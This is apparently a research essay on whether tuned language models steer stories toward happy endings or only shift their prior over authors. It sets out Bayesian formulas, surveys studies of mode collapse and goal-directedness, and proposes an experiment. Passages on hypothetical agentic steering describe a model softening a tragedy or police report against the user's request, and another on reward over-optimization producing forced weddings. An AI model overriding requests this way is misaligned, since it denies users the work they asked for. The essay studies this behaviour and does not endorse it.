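A tuned model's lean toward happy endings, whatever its cause, could take two forms. The model could favor happy endings as such, which is steering, or it could predict more upbeat authors and otherwise work as before, which is a shifted prior. On a single prompt, the two can produce the same share of happy endings. Their results differ when the prefix reveals a lot about its author, although a very strong prior can look like steering until the evidence is overwhelming.

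### The two formulas

The shifted author prior treats the model as a mixture of authors:

P(ending | prefix) = sum over authors of P(author | prefix) × P(ending | author, prefix)

The first term is each author's weight given the text so far, and the second is the probability that the author would give this story that ending. By Bayes' rule, the first term is proportional to the author's prior weight times the probability that the author would have written the text so far. Tuning changes only the prior weights, so each author still ends the story as before.

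Marks and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which a base model implicitly represents many hypotheses about who wrote a text. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it, so training on cheerful stories would raise the weight of hypotheses that the author is cheerful.

A tilt acts on the stories instead. It has the same form as the target of preference tuning, but its reward r depends only on the ending:

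P_tuned(story | prefix) ∝ P_base(story | prefix) × exp(r/β)

In the simplest form of outcome steering, r/β might be 0 for every story with a happy ending and −1.39 for every story with an unhappy one. The weight of each unhappy story is then multiplied by exp(−1.39), or about a quarter, so the odds of a happy ending rise by a factor of about 4 whatever the prefix. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4.)

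A tilt also changes sentences long before the ending. Suppose the base model is equally likely to have Anders sit down and talk or burn the log, and that 80% of the stories where he sits down end happily, compared with 10% of those where he burns the log. After a tilt of 4, he sits down in 72% of the stories. To write such stories one token at a time, a model needs something that works like an estimate of how likely each sentence is to lead to a happy ending. But a shifted prior would have the same effect, because upbeat authors more often have Anders sit down.

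### A tilt is also a prediction

With its usual penalty, RLHF maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible solution is the tilt formula, with the starting model in the role of the base model. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to write the highest-scoring text every time.

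*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the objective is highest when the trained model matches the tilted distribution. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the two, which is zero only when they are identical.

The same formula is an application of Bayes' rule. For example, a magazine editor might receive 100 stories from the base model's authors, 55 of them with happy endings, and print every happy one but only one in four of the unhappy ones. The editor would print those 55 and about 11 of the other 45, so 83% of the printed stories would end happily. A model that predicted what appears in this magazine would produce exactly the tilted distribution. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, it would be predicting text conditioned on a signal of approval. A happy ending always triggers the signal, and an unhappy one triggers it a quarter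 of the time.

The magazine also shows how far the two hypotheses overlap. Suppose half of the submissions come from upbeat authors, who end stories happily 90% of the time, and half from bleak authors, who do so 20% of the time. The upbeat authors end up with 70% of the printed stories, which is a shift in author weights. But the editor also selects among each author's stories, so half of the bleak authors' printed stories end happily, compared with 20% of the ones they submitted. Changing the author weights alone can't change the share of happy endings within an author's stories, so a test that separates the hypotheses has to measure that share.

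This describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that develops the Bayesian view, distinguishes the result about the optimum from the stronger hypothesis that models trained in practice are best seen as conditional predictors. The proof supports only the result about the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Real rewards also depend on much more than the ending.

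### When the prefix points to a bleak author

With the same two groups of authors, base weights of 50:50 give 55% happy endings, and tuned weights of 90:10 give 83% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%). A tilt of 4 also gives 83%, so the endings alone can't show whether tuning steered the stories or shifted the prior over authors, however many stories are sampled from this prompt.

If each sentence of the prefix is 1.35 times as likely to come from a bleak author as from an upbeat one, ten sentences are about 20 times as likely to come from a bleak author, and twenty are about 400 times as likely. Under the shifted prior, odds of 9 to 1 for an upbeat author become 9 to 20 after ten sentences, which is a probability of 31%. The share of happy endings is then 0.31 × 90% + 0.69 × 20%, or about 42%. Under the tilt, the base model's share after the same prefix is 23%, and multiplying the odds of a happy ending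 by 4 raises it to 55%.

| Evidence for a bleak author | Base model | Shifted prior, 90:10 | Tilt of 4 | Shifted prior, 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| 20 to 1 | 23% | 42% | 55% | 89% |
| 400 to 1 | 20% | 22% | 50% | 70% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 26% |

The evidence for a bleak author soon outweighs the 90:10 prior, and the share of happy endings falls toward 20%, the rate among bleak authors. With the tilt, the share levels off at 50%, because the tilt multiplies the odds of a happy ending by 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds.

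In the last column, with author weights of 999 to 1, the model still ends 70% of its stories happily after evidence of 400 to 1, a larger share than the tilt produces. A researcher who stopped there would probably conclude that the model steers. The share drops to 26% only after about thirty-one such sentences, when the evidence reaches 10,000 to 1.

Ordinary prompts don't show how strong the prior is, either. If upbeat authors ended their stories happily 83% of the time instead of 90%, a 999:1 prior would also give 83% happy endings on a prompt with no evidence about the author.

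A similar sudden change appears outside fiction. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then asked it whether a new statement was something it would say. With more examples, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off.

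Their formula has the same structure as the mixture here:

log odds of the persona = log prior odds + evidence from the examples

The researchers also altered the model's internal activations, which the formula treats as a change in the prior. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at alteration strengths that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

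This makes the shifted prior a credible account of how tuned models can behave, but two details limit what it implies for stories. First, Bigelow and colleagues chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, which would tend to exclude any bias that persists however much evidence the model sees. Second, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If that holds for fiction, twenty bleak sentences may shift the model's odds by much less than 400 to 1.

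### What the unhappy stories look like

The endings on one prompt can't settle the question, but other features of the same stories might. Suppose that 40% of upbeat authors' stories and 10% of bleak authors' stories contain one-sentence paragraphs, and that using them doesn't affect the ending. About 13% of the base model's unhappy stories would then have such paragraphs.

A tilt leaves that figure at 13%, because it lowers the weight of all unhappy stories equally. Under the 90:10 prior, upbeat authors write just over half of the unhappy stories, and the figure doubles to 26%. More of the tuned model's sad stories would then read like the work of writers who are usually cheerful.

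Real tuning changes paragraph length and many other features for other reasons, so the comparison would need features that raters are unlikely to care about, ideally several.

### What an agent would do beyond a tilt

A tilt of 4 makes a story at most four times as likely as it was under the base model. Suppose Anders drowns on the second page, and only 1 in 1,000 of the base model's continuations then ends happily. With the tilt, about 4 in 1,000 do. An agent set on a happy ending would look for another way to reach one after the drowning. For example, Marit's husband might turn out to be alive in a hospital up the coast.

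In biology, *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) names persistence and plasticity as the signature features of goal-directed systems. Persistence means returning to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity means finding the path from many different starting points. The hospital scene would be an example of persistence that makes the story less plausible.

One way to look for such behavior is to take the tuned model's odds of a happy ending after each prefix and divide them by the base model's odds after the same prefix. Under a tilt, this ratio stays at 4. Under the 90:10 prior, it falls from 4 with no evidence to 2.4 when the evidence is 20 to 1 and 1.1 when it is 400 to 1. Under agentic steering, it should rise when something blocks the easy route.

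A very strong prior can also make the ratio rise. With author weights of 999 to 1, the ratio goes from about 7 with no evidence to about 26 when the evidence is 20 to 1, because the base model has responded to the bleak sentences and the tuned model hasn't yet. Killing Anders is itself evidence of a bleak author, so a fair test would have to establish the author firmly before blocking the route.

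Ability is another confounder, since a model may fail to rescue an ending because it can't think of a believable way to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this with a score:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

The researchers asked models to build towers from blocks and estimated the models' abilities from separate subtasks. In another test, a 15-block tower collapsed partway through, and they recorded whether the model started again.

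For stories, the base model could replace random performance as the baseline. Suppose that after Anders drowns, the base model ends 5% of its continuations happily, while the tuned model ends 20% happily, or 80% when the prompt asks for a happy ending. The score is (20 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 0.2, which is low because the tuned model can end most of these stories happily but usually doesn't unless asked.

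A low score wouldn't rule out a goal. Most of the early-2025 models in Everitt and colleagues' study fell short of full goal-directedness even on goals they were explicitly given, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's behavior depended on task difficulty but was robust to changes that left the difficulty the same. So it would help to compare rescues of happy endings with equally difficult rescues of unhappy ones.

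An agent would also pursue the same outcome in different roles and against instructions. It might add a consoling last paragraph to a tragedy the user asked for, or soften the end of an invented police report. A tilt could also persist across roles, but it would have little effect against a firm request. If the base model writes happy endings 2% of the time under such a request, a tilt of 4 raises that to less than 8%. Marks and colleagues found that a tuned Claude model predicted coin flips in favor of the task it preferred, which is one hint of a preference that extends beyond the assistant's role.

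### Does a tilt count as a goal?

Some definitions would count even a plain tilt as goal-directed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose that a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it optimizes some outcome. Their model of an imperfect optimizer uses the same exponential form as the tilt. A mouse that turns toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, where 0 is random and 0.69 is perfect. A random mouse with a tilt of 4 would behave the same way.

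If we treat a story's ending as a single choice, the base model, with 55% happy endings, scores about 0.005, and the tuned model, with 83%, scores about 0.24. The shifted prior also gives 83%, so it gets the same score on that prompt. A base model that imitated only the upbeat authors would score even higher, at 0.37. On one prompt, then, a high score can reflect the authors' goals as easily as the model's.

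A system can also pursue a goal without visible planning. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" describes it far more simply than a list of its weights would. The paper contrasts this with a thermostat, which is about equally easy to describe as a mechanism or as something that tries to keep a room warm. A tilted story model seems closer to the thermostat, because "it favors happy endings by a factor of four" is no simpler than "it predicts what that editor prints".

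The case for a predictor is also strong. Korbak and colleagues point out that one can also obtain a conditioned distribution by discarding unacceptable samples. If someone deletes three of every four unhappy stories from a base model's output, the remaining stories follow the tilted distribution, but the person deleting them did the steering and the base model hasn't acquired a goal.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It defines agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions had different effects. A trained model with fixed weights generally fails this test, while the training process passes, because changing those effects during training would have produced a different model.

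Language models complicate that verdict because they can read about new effects in the prompt. Suppose the prefix establishes that every reconciliation in Marit's village leads to a murder. A model that steers toward happy endings should then keep Marit and Anders apart. A model that only predicts upbeat authors well should do the same, since those authors would notice the danger too. Keeping them apart therefore wouldn't show whether the goal belongs to the model or to an author it imitates.

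Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which tuning creates a simple mechanism, or router, that chooses which persona the model enacts. In fiction, the router could switch to a gentler author whenever the plot turned dark. Each paragraph would resemble the work of some human author, but the story would keep returning to a happy ending. This would violate the mixture formula, because a dark turn would lower the weight of bleak authors when it should raise it.

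Some researchers doubt that behavior can settle questions like these. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure, partly because it is hard to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

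In stories, a model that seems to steer toward happy endings might instead be steering toward resolved endings, or toward whatever raters approve of. A prefix that separates these possibilities would help, such as the opening of a tragedy whose only neat resolution is sad. A romance that will end happily whatever the model steers toward would reveal very little. But researchers can still check how a model's endings change from prefix to prefix without agreeing on what counts as a goal.

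### Predictions that could separate them

We can also compare sharpening, which should lower the share of happy endings after a bleak prefix. With evidence of 20 to 1 and an exponent of 2, the base model's 23% would fall to about 8%, if we again treat each kind of ending as a single outcome.

Naming an author in the prompt should provide enough evidence to override a shifted prior, provided the model writes as that author. It may instead write as a cheerful assistant imitating the author, in which case the shifted prior could still affect the story.

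The table describes pure cases, and a real model could combine several of them.

| Hypothesis | Bleak prefix | Named bleak author | Blocked route to a happy ending | Traits irrelevant to the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Endings even bleaker than the base model's | The author's most common ending becomes more common | The likeliest remaining ending becomes more common | Common traits become more common |
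| Shifted author prior | The lean fades as evidence builds, perhaps late and suddenly | The lean disappears if the model accepts the name | Recoveries as often as the likely authors would write them | They shift toward upbeat authors' habits, even in unhappy stories |
| Tilt | The odds of a happy ending rise by the same factor as elsewhere | The same factor | The same factor, so rare recoveries stay rare | Unchanged among stories with the same ending |
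| Agentic steering | The lean persists and may strengthen | The lean persists | New and less plausible routes appear, and the factor rises | They change only where that helps to reach the ending |

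## Changing the story or the instructions and watching the ending

Researchers can test these predictions by changing a story partway through, or changing the instructions, and checking whether the ending changes too. The experiments so far are evidence against a mild shifted prior and suggest that models largely follow requests for darker material. They don't show that any widely used model steers its stories toward happy endings, mainly because hardly any of the experiments measured endings.

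### Every story ends at a wedding

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) describes a GPT model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. Whatever opening the model received from a collection of fiction, it ended up describing a wedding party. Janus heard this from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and whose team had trained the model.

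The story usually reached the wedding in a way that made sense. But at least once, the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

Janus suggested that the section break might be a form of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position where more outcomes are possible. After a break, the earlier text no longer limits what can happen. Janus predicted that the model would insert a break more often when the opening offered no short, plausible path to a wedding, and even more often if its training continued.

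A reply in the comments gave a simpler explanation for the weddings. The sentiment scorer was probably weak and more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding got the highest score no matter how the story began.

That explains why the stories end in weddings, and a plain tilt toward weddings could explain the section break. Suppose that after a grim opening, the base model brings the same story to a wedding in 1 of 100,000 continuations, and breaks off to start a new story with a wedding in 1 of 10,000. The tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. If it is strong enough, nearly every continuation contains a wedding, and ten of every eleven weddings follow a section break. After a cheerful opening, weddings within the original story might be more common than weddings in a new one. Janus's first prediction would therefore come true without any planning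 beyond what a tilt requires.

The case is fairly good evidence that a reward can produce steering, since no plausible group of authors would end every story at a wedding. But it is a second-hand recollection without counts, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated it further. It is also weak evidence about ordinary preference tuning because, as Christiano pointed out in the same reply, different prompts lead to different high-scoring responses when the reward depends on how well a response fits the request.

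### Edited answers that return to a template

Janus also tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, by editing its text and letting it continue. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model answered that there was no one answer and ended by leaving the matter to the individual. Janus changed a word in the first sentence and had the model continue with the most likely token at each step. The model adapted its answer to the change, then ended in almost the same words. After a more unusual edit, about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the last sentence matched the original exactly.

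Janus called such endings attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. One further edit, however, produced a different ending. Janus found no similar attractors in davinci, an older base model, even at low temperatures.

Such persistence is one of the signs of goal-directedness that Lee and McShea list, but sharpening explains this case about as well. If tuning has made one closing sentence far more likely than any other, an edit about shadows wouldn't necessarily change that. Janus doubted that a simple change of temperature was responsible, because raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference and raising it to 1.9 soon produced nonsense. But the attractor is a noncommittal stock answer, so it isn't evidence of a preference for happy endings.

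One of janus's examples was a comic story narrated by a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator kept leaving soon after the story began, even when janus restarted it from a later point. The 2023 post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* gave a similar opening to the base model davinci at a low temperature. The narrator left in six of the first ten continuations, so the base model already showed some of this tendency.

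That post mainly disputed the supposed cause. Janus's original title had blamed RLHF, but Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF but didn't show the earlier model's tendency to give 97 as a random number. Across four prompts, the 2023 post didn't find that the base model's answers were consistently the most varied.

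A commenter objected that measuring variety from one token to the next could miss the effect entirely. A model could vary its wording throughout and still end every story at a wedding. Any test for steering therefore has to compare the endings.

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, repeated the editing test with the chat version of Llama 2. When prompted with "Grace Hopper was", the model wrote about the computer scientist in only four distinct ways. Mohammadi cut off one of these biographies after "She was" and added "not". The model then wrote that she was not 9 but 114 when she died in 1992 (she was actually 85), and returned to its usual account of her career.

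Mohammadi says this makes the tuned model look more like a goal-directed agent that has already decided what to say. The example is weak evidence for that, because any model that predicts biographies well would return to Hopper's career. A tuned model that returned to a happy ending after an edit would be better evidence, because no historical facts determine how a story continues.

### Newer tests of altered text

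No one seems to have repeated these tests on story endings from a 2025 or 2026 model. In newer experiments, researchers alter a model's text and observe what follows, but they measure how predictable the text is or what it is about.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a measure called the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures uncertainty, so the result is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between. A fair die would score 6. Tuned models generally scored between a fifth and a half as high as their base models.

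The researchers then replaced the start of the text with random tokens and let each model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. Base models therefore also return to a narrow range of continuations after a disturbance, although tuning made that range narrower. The branching factor can't show whether a model returns to the same ending.

On a story-writing task, the training stage that narrowed the output the most differed between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate training pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then lowered it to about 2.17. These results support the 2023 post's view that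 reinforcement learning isn't uniquely responsible for narrow output.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is consistent with a shifted prior. When a base model was unsure how to continue an answer, a small tuned model supplied the next word. A few of these words, mostly near the start, made the base model's output much narrower. They conclude that tuning mainly selects narrow paths that the base model already contains. However, the experiment used answers to ordinary requests, and a model's tendency to save the hero may work differently from its tendency to open an answer with "Sure".

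Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested whether inserting a passage into a model's text has a lasting effect. GPT-4o mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted the passage partway through. The study grouped similar texts into clusters and recorded whether each run left its original cluster and was still outside it at the end.

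The result depended on how much of the text remained in the model's context. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs left their cluster and stayed away after an insertion of 400 tokens, the longest tested in that setting. When it kept everything, the share rose to between 75% and 80% for insertions of 1,500 tokens. A predictor that treats the inserted passage as evidence should behave this way, whereas a strong attractor should have pulled more of the runs back. However, the clusters don't measure mood, so texts in different clusters could all end warmly.

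Kaplanski also compared pairs of runs with no insertion and found that they ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Without such a control, researchers could easily mistake chance differences for an effect of the edit.

Some patterns persist when the instructions change. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models that repeatedly paraphrased a text fell into a cycle of alternating versions. Switching at random between four prompts didn't break the cycle, and neither did switching between models. But a paraphrase has to keep the original meaning, so it allows much less freedom than a story does.

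### More of the author's own story

The best available test of a shifted prior is Li and colleagues' breakdown of their *New Yorker* results by prefix length. The longest prefixes contain more than twice as much of the author's writing as the shortest. If tuning only changed the probabilities the model initially assigns to different authors, the gap between the model and the human authors should shrink as the prefix grows.

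The table gives the percentage of sentences with emotional charge, meaning conflict, surprise or curiosity, in the text after each cut.

| Share of story in the prefix | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Human minus RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.0 | 70.7 | 42.5 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 20.9 |
| 60% | 41.8 | 77.9 | 40.2 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| 80% | 40.6 | 83.2 | 34.3 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 19.9 |
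| 90% | 39.5 | 84.9 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |

The fully tuned model's gap, its distance from the authors in style, and its excess of neutral sentences all hardly change. The excess is 16.0 points at the first cut and 17.5 at the last.

A mild shift in the prior is unlikely to produce these numbers. At these authors' average sentence length, a 3,000-word story has almost 190 sentences, so even the shortest prefix would contain about 75. In the earlier worked example, twenty bleak sentences were enough to undo a prior of 90 to 10, so a prior of that strength should leave almost no gap at any of the four cuts. A much stronger prior could leave a gap at the 40% cut, but we would expect the gap to narrow by the 90% cut.

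A tilt fits better. The fully tuned model's odds of writing a charged sentence are between 0.37 and 0.38 times the human authors' odds at every cut, close to the constant factor a tilt predicts. However, the hypothesis concerns the base model's odds, and the factor relative to those falls from about a ninth to about a twenty-third. Most of that change comes from the base model, whose stories become more charged while the human ones become slightly less so. The base model's overlong sentences and missing instructions make it a poor reference here.

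A different kind of shifted prior would also produce a constant gap. The tuned models received each story inside a chat request to continue it, so after the cut they may have predicted what an AI assistant would write when given half a story, rather than what the human author would write. More pages by the human author would be little evidence of how the assistant writes. This possibility is the main reason not to treat the table as strong evidence for steering.

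The SFT column shows a separate pattern, with the model matching the human authors at the first cut but falling more than 10 points below them at the last. It seems to calm its stories near the end much more than the authors do. This may be because the stories in its training examples end calmly, but nobody has checked this.

The published breakdown doesn't separate warmth from sadness, so it doesn't measure happiness. The cuts also measure different spans of text, from more than half of the story after the first cut to only the final tenth after the last.

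### Hopeful, cynical and cautious writers

Researchers can tell the model what kind of writer to be instead of changing the story. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5 in *Narrative Landscape*. The model had to plan a story by choosing 20 constraints from a list of 200 covering events, style, characters and setting. The list came from the group's earlier study, *Style over Story* (2025).

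One role was a hopeful writer whose characters find redemption or success "even under dire circumstances". Another was a cynical writer who shows good intentions failing. A transgressive writer was told to avoid easy resolutions, and a safety-minded writer was told to provide "unambiguous closure" and avoid disturbing material.

To see how consistent the choices were, the researchers compared pairs of runs with the same role:

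similarity = constraints in both lists ÷ constraints in either list

Two lists of 20 constraints that have 10 in common contain 30 distinct constraints in total, so their similarity is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The middle column below shows the published averages converted back into numbers of shared constraints.

| Role | Choices shared by two runs, out of 20 | Different constraints used over all runs |
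|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 9 | 123 |
| Transgressive | about 10 | 111 |
| Pessimistic | about 10 | 110 |
| Optimistic | about 10 | 109 |
| Safety-minded | about 12 | 87 |

The optimistic and pessimistic writer roles were almost equally consistent, but they favored very different constraints. The researchers show this difference on a map of the choices but don't report how many constraints the two roles had in common, so its size is unclear. The safety-minded role had the largest effect on variety.

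These results are modest evidence against a strong preference for happy stories in GPT-5. If it had one, the cynical writer's plans should have stayed close to the hopeful writer's. The results fit a shifted prior, because a description of the author should override the default author. They also fit a tilt, because a tilt has little effect against a firm request.

Choosing constraints is only planning, though, and a model could plan a bleak story and still soften the ending. Checking whether the basic role's choices are closer to the optimist's than to the pessimist's would show whether GPT-5 plans hopeful stories by default.

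### Villains and requested tragedies

Asking a model to play a villain tests whether it can write badly behaved characters at all. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. AI raters deducted points for behavior that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists.

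The failures don't look much like a pull toward harmony. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their exchange into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The model could write open hostility more easily than deceit, so it kept the conflict but lost the queen's cunning.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty portraying villains to safety training, and the traits with the heaviest penalties among villains include hypocrisy and deceit. But their leaderboard has no base models, which might portray the same characters just as poorly. The penalties for individual traits also fit the explanation only loosely, since paragons described as loyal lost 3.43 points, slightly more than the 3.33 lost by villains described as cruel. And because a kind author can write a convincing villain, the study provides little evidence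 about which authors a model expects, and none about how the stories end.

Requests for unhappy endings are more relevant, but the newer evidence is limited. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4o mini was asked for positive, neutral or negative endings, with or without the word "very". The endings were more positive than requested, even when the request was for a negative one, and rarely reached either extreme.

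The scores came from VADER, a program that relies mainly on a list of rated words. It would probably score "She loved him and hoped he had found peace" as positive, although the man is dead. So GPT-4o mini may have described unhappy events in gentle language. That would fit the older test by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, in which ChatGPT labelled all 100 requested negative endings as negative.

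One example in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) leaves almost no room for a happy ending. The models had to write a new ending to a story about a girl named Kimmy on a class trip to Paris, given that her plane had crashed and killed everyone on board. An Olmo model wrote that no positive or alternative ending was possible. Versions trained further with reinforcement learning wrote of wreckage on the ocean floor and "silent sorrow". The closest thing to consolation in the printed samples is the line "Her story inspired many."

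None of the printed endings brings Kimmy back, though a determined agent might have done so. This is only weak evidence against agentic steering, because it comes from a single very short story and the task was to stay consistent with the crash.

### A protocol for the missing experiment

A better experiment would use an open model family such as OLMo 3 to compare the base model with each tuned version. Every version should receive the story as plain text, with a title and no request. The tuned versions should also receive it inside a chat request. If the lean toward happy endings appears only in chat, the model is probably writing as an assistant.

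Human writers could produce forty new openings to use as prefixes, so that no model would have seen them in training. Each opening would have four 80-sentence versions, with 0, 10, 20 or 80 sentences in a consistently harsh voice and the rest neutral. Keeping the length constant separates the effect of bleakness from the effect of length. The events should also stay the same across versions, because a grim event could rule out a happy ending by itself. A matching set in a warm voice would show whether the model resists every strong mood or only dark ones.

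Some copies would also carry the byline of an author such as Thomas Hardy, whose best-known novels end unhappily. The change in the base model's endings would show how much evidence the name provides about how the story ends. If the tuned model is predicting the same author, its endings should change by the same amount.

To block the obvious happy ending, the researchers would take the harshest version, which has already established the author, and add a sentence such as "Anders drowned." They should choose blocks that still leave the base model ending about 5% of stories happily. If it did so in only 1 of 1,000, even a fourfold increase would be hard to detect. A second set would block the obvious unhappy ending instead, to control for ability.

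Two readers who don't know which model or person wrote each continuation would then judge how the main character is doing at the end. They would separately record whether the conflict is settled and whether the narrator states a moral. The set should include human continuations of the same openings. The researchers could calculate the share of happy endings twice, counting all unfinished stories first as happy and then as unhappy.

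Five continuations of each opening would give 200 endings per condition. The margin of error would be about 7 points, or somewhat more because continuations of the same opening tend to be alike. In the worked example, after strong evidence of a bleak author, a 90:10 prior produced a share of 22% and a tilt of 4 produced 50%, a difference large enough for this sample to detect. As in Kaplanski's study, two sets of continuations from the same unedited prefix would show how much the results vary by chance.

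Finally, the base model would score how plausible each ending is by its average log probability per token. Tuned models write more predictable text in general, so the useful quantity is a difference between two differences:

relative plausibility = (happy − unhappy, tuned model) − (happy − unhappy, base model)

Under a pure tilt, this number should be zero, because the mix of stories within each kind of ending stays the same. An agent that invents unlikely rescues should make it negative.

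The table gives the result each hypothesis predicts if the tuned model has four times the base model's odds of a happy ending on neutral prefixes. The prediction for sharpening uses an exponent of 2 instead.

| Hypothesis | Happy endings as the voice gets harsher | Happy endings after the block (base model: 5%) | Relative plausibility after the block | Plain text or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Fall below the base model's share | Under 1% | Near zero | Both |
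| Shifted prior over the story's authors | Approach the base model's share | About 5% | Near zero | Both |
| Model writes as an assistant | Stay above the base model's share in chat | Depends on how the assistant would handle the block | Could go either way | Mainly chat |
| Tilt | Keep four times the base model's odds | About 17% | Zero | Both |
| Agentic steering | Keep at least four times the base model's odds | Above 17% | Negative | Probably both |

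A pilot could use only the neutral and harshest versions of the forty openings, given as plain text to the base and DPO versions of one model. If each model continued each text five times, readers would have 800 endings to judge. The results would show whether the positivity bias weakens when the author is clearly bleak.

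## Evidence from inside the model

Behavioral tests have trouble distinguishing a model that steers a story toward an ending from one that has a very strong prior about what kind of author is writing. A model's internal activity might distinguish the two by showing whether it represents the ending in advance or a kind of author, and which of these representations changes the text. So far, researchers have found that models plan a few words ahead and represent characters in ways that can be adjusted, but neither finding is about how a story ends.

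For each token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in them that accompanies a concept, then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the text changes. The second step, usually called activation steering, is needed because a pattern can accompany a concept without influencing what the model writes. The term is unrelated to a model steering its own stories.

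### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken its activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

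When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote toward "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" changed the next line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the planned word had shaped the words before it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or the model sometimes improvises.

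*What's the plan?* (2026) extended the result to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. Adding an average difference in activations changed the rhyme a model was going to write, or its answer to a question, along with the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first.

None of this shows a preference about endings. A couplet has to rhyme, so a model that predicts poets well needs to choose the rhyme early, and nothing suggests that Claude preferred a poem about a rabbit. Nor is it evidence against a preference that the model wrote toward "green", because the researchers replaced its target instead of obstructing it. The rhyme was also only seven words away, while the supper at which Marit and Anders make peace could be thousands of words away.

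### Passages that keep coming back

Longer answers from tuned models can also repeat the same passages in the same places. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base and tuned versions of Llama 2, among other models. They chose sampling settings that made the wording of base and tuned answers about equally varied overall. They then aligned the answers using software for comparing biological sequences and looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least 20% of the answers.

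The tuned model's answers shared several of these passages in the same order, with more varied text in between, while the base model's answers to the same prompt shared none. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and the end, so answers that diverged in the middle tended to become similar again.

Anchor spans resemble a stock ending that a story returns to, but the printed examples answer questions such as how Python differs from JavaScript, and a standard closing paragraph is unsurprising in such answers. Sharpening could also produce anchor spans, and the evidence comes from Llama 2, a 2023 model. More recent evidence of narrow output, such as Yang and colleagues' branching factors and the many stories about lighthouse keepers, also doesn't show whether the model represents an ending before writing it.

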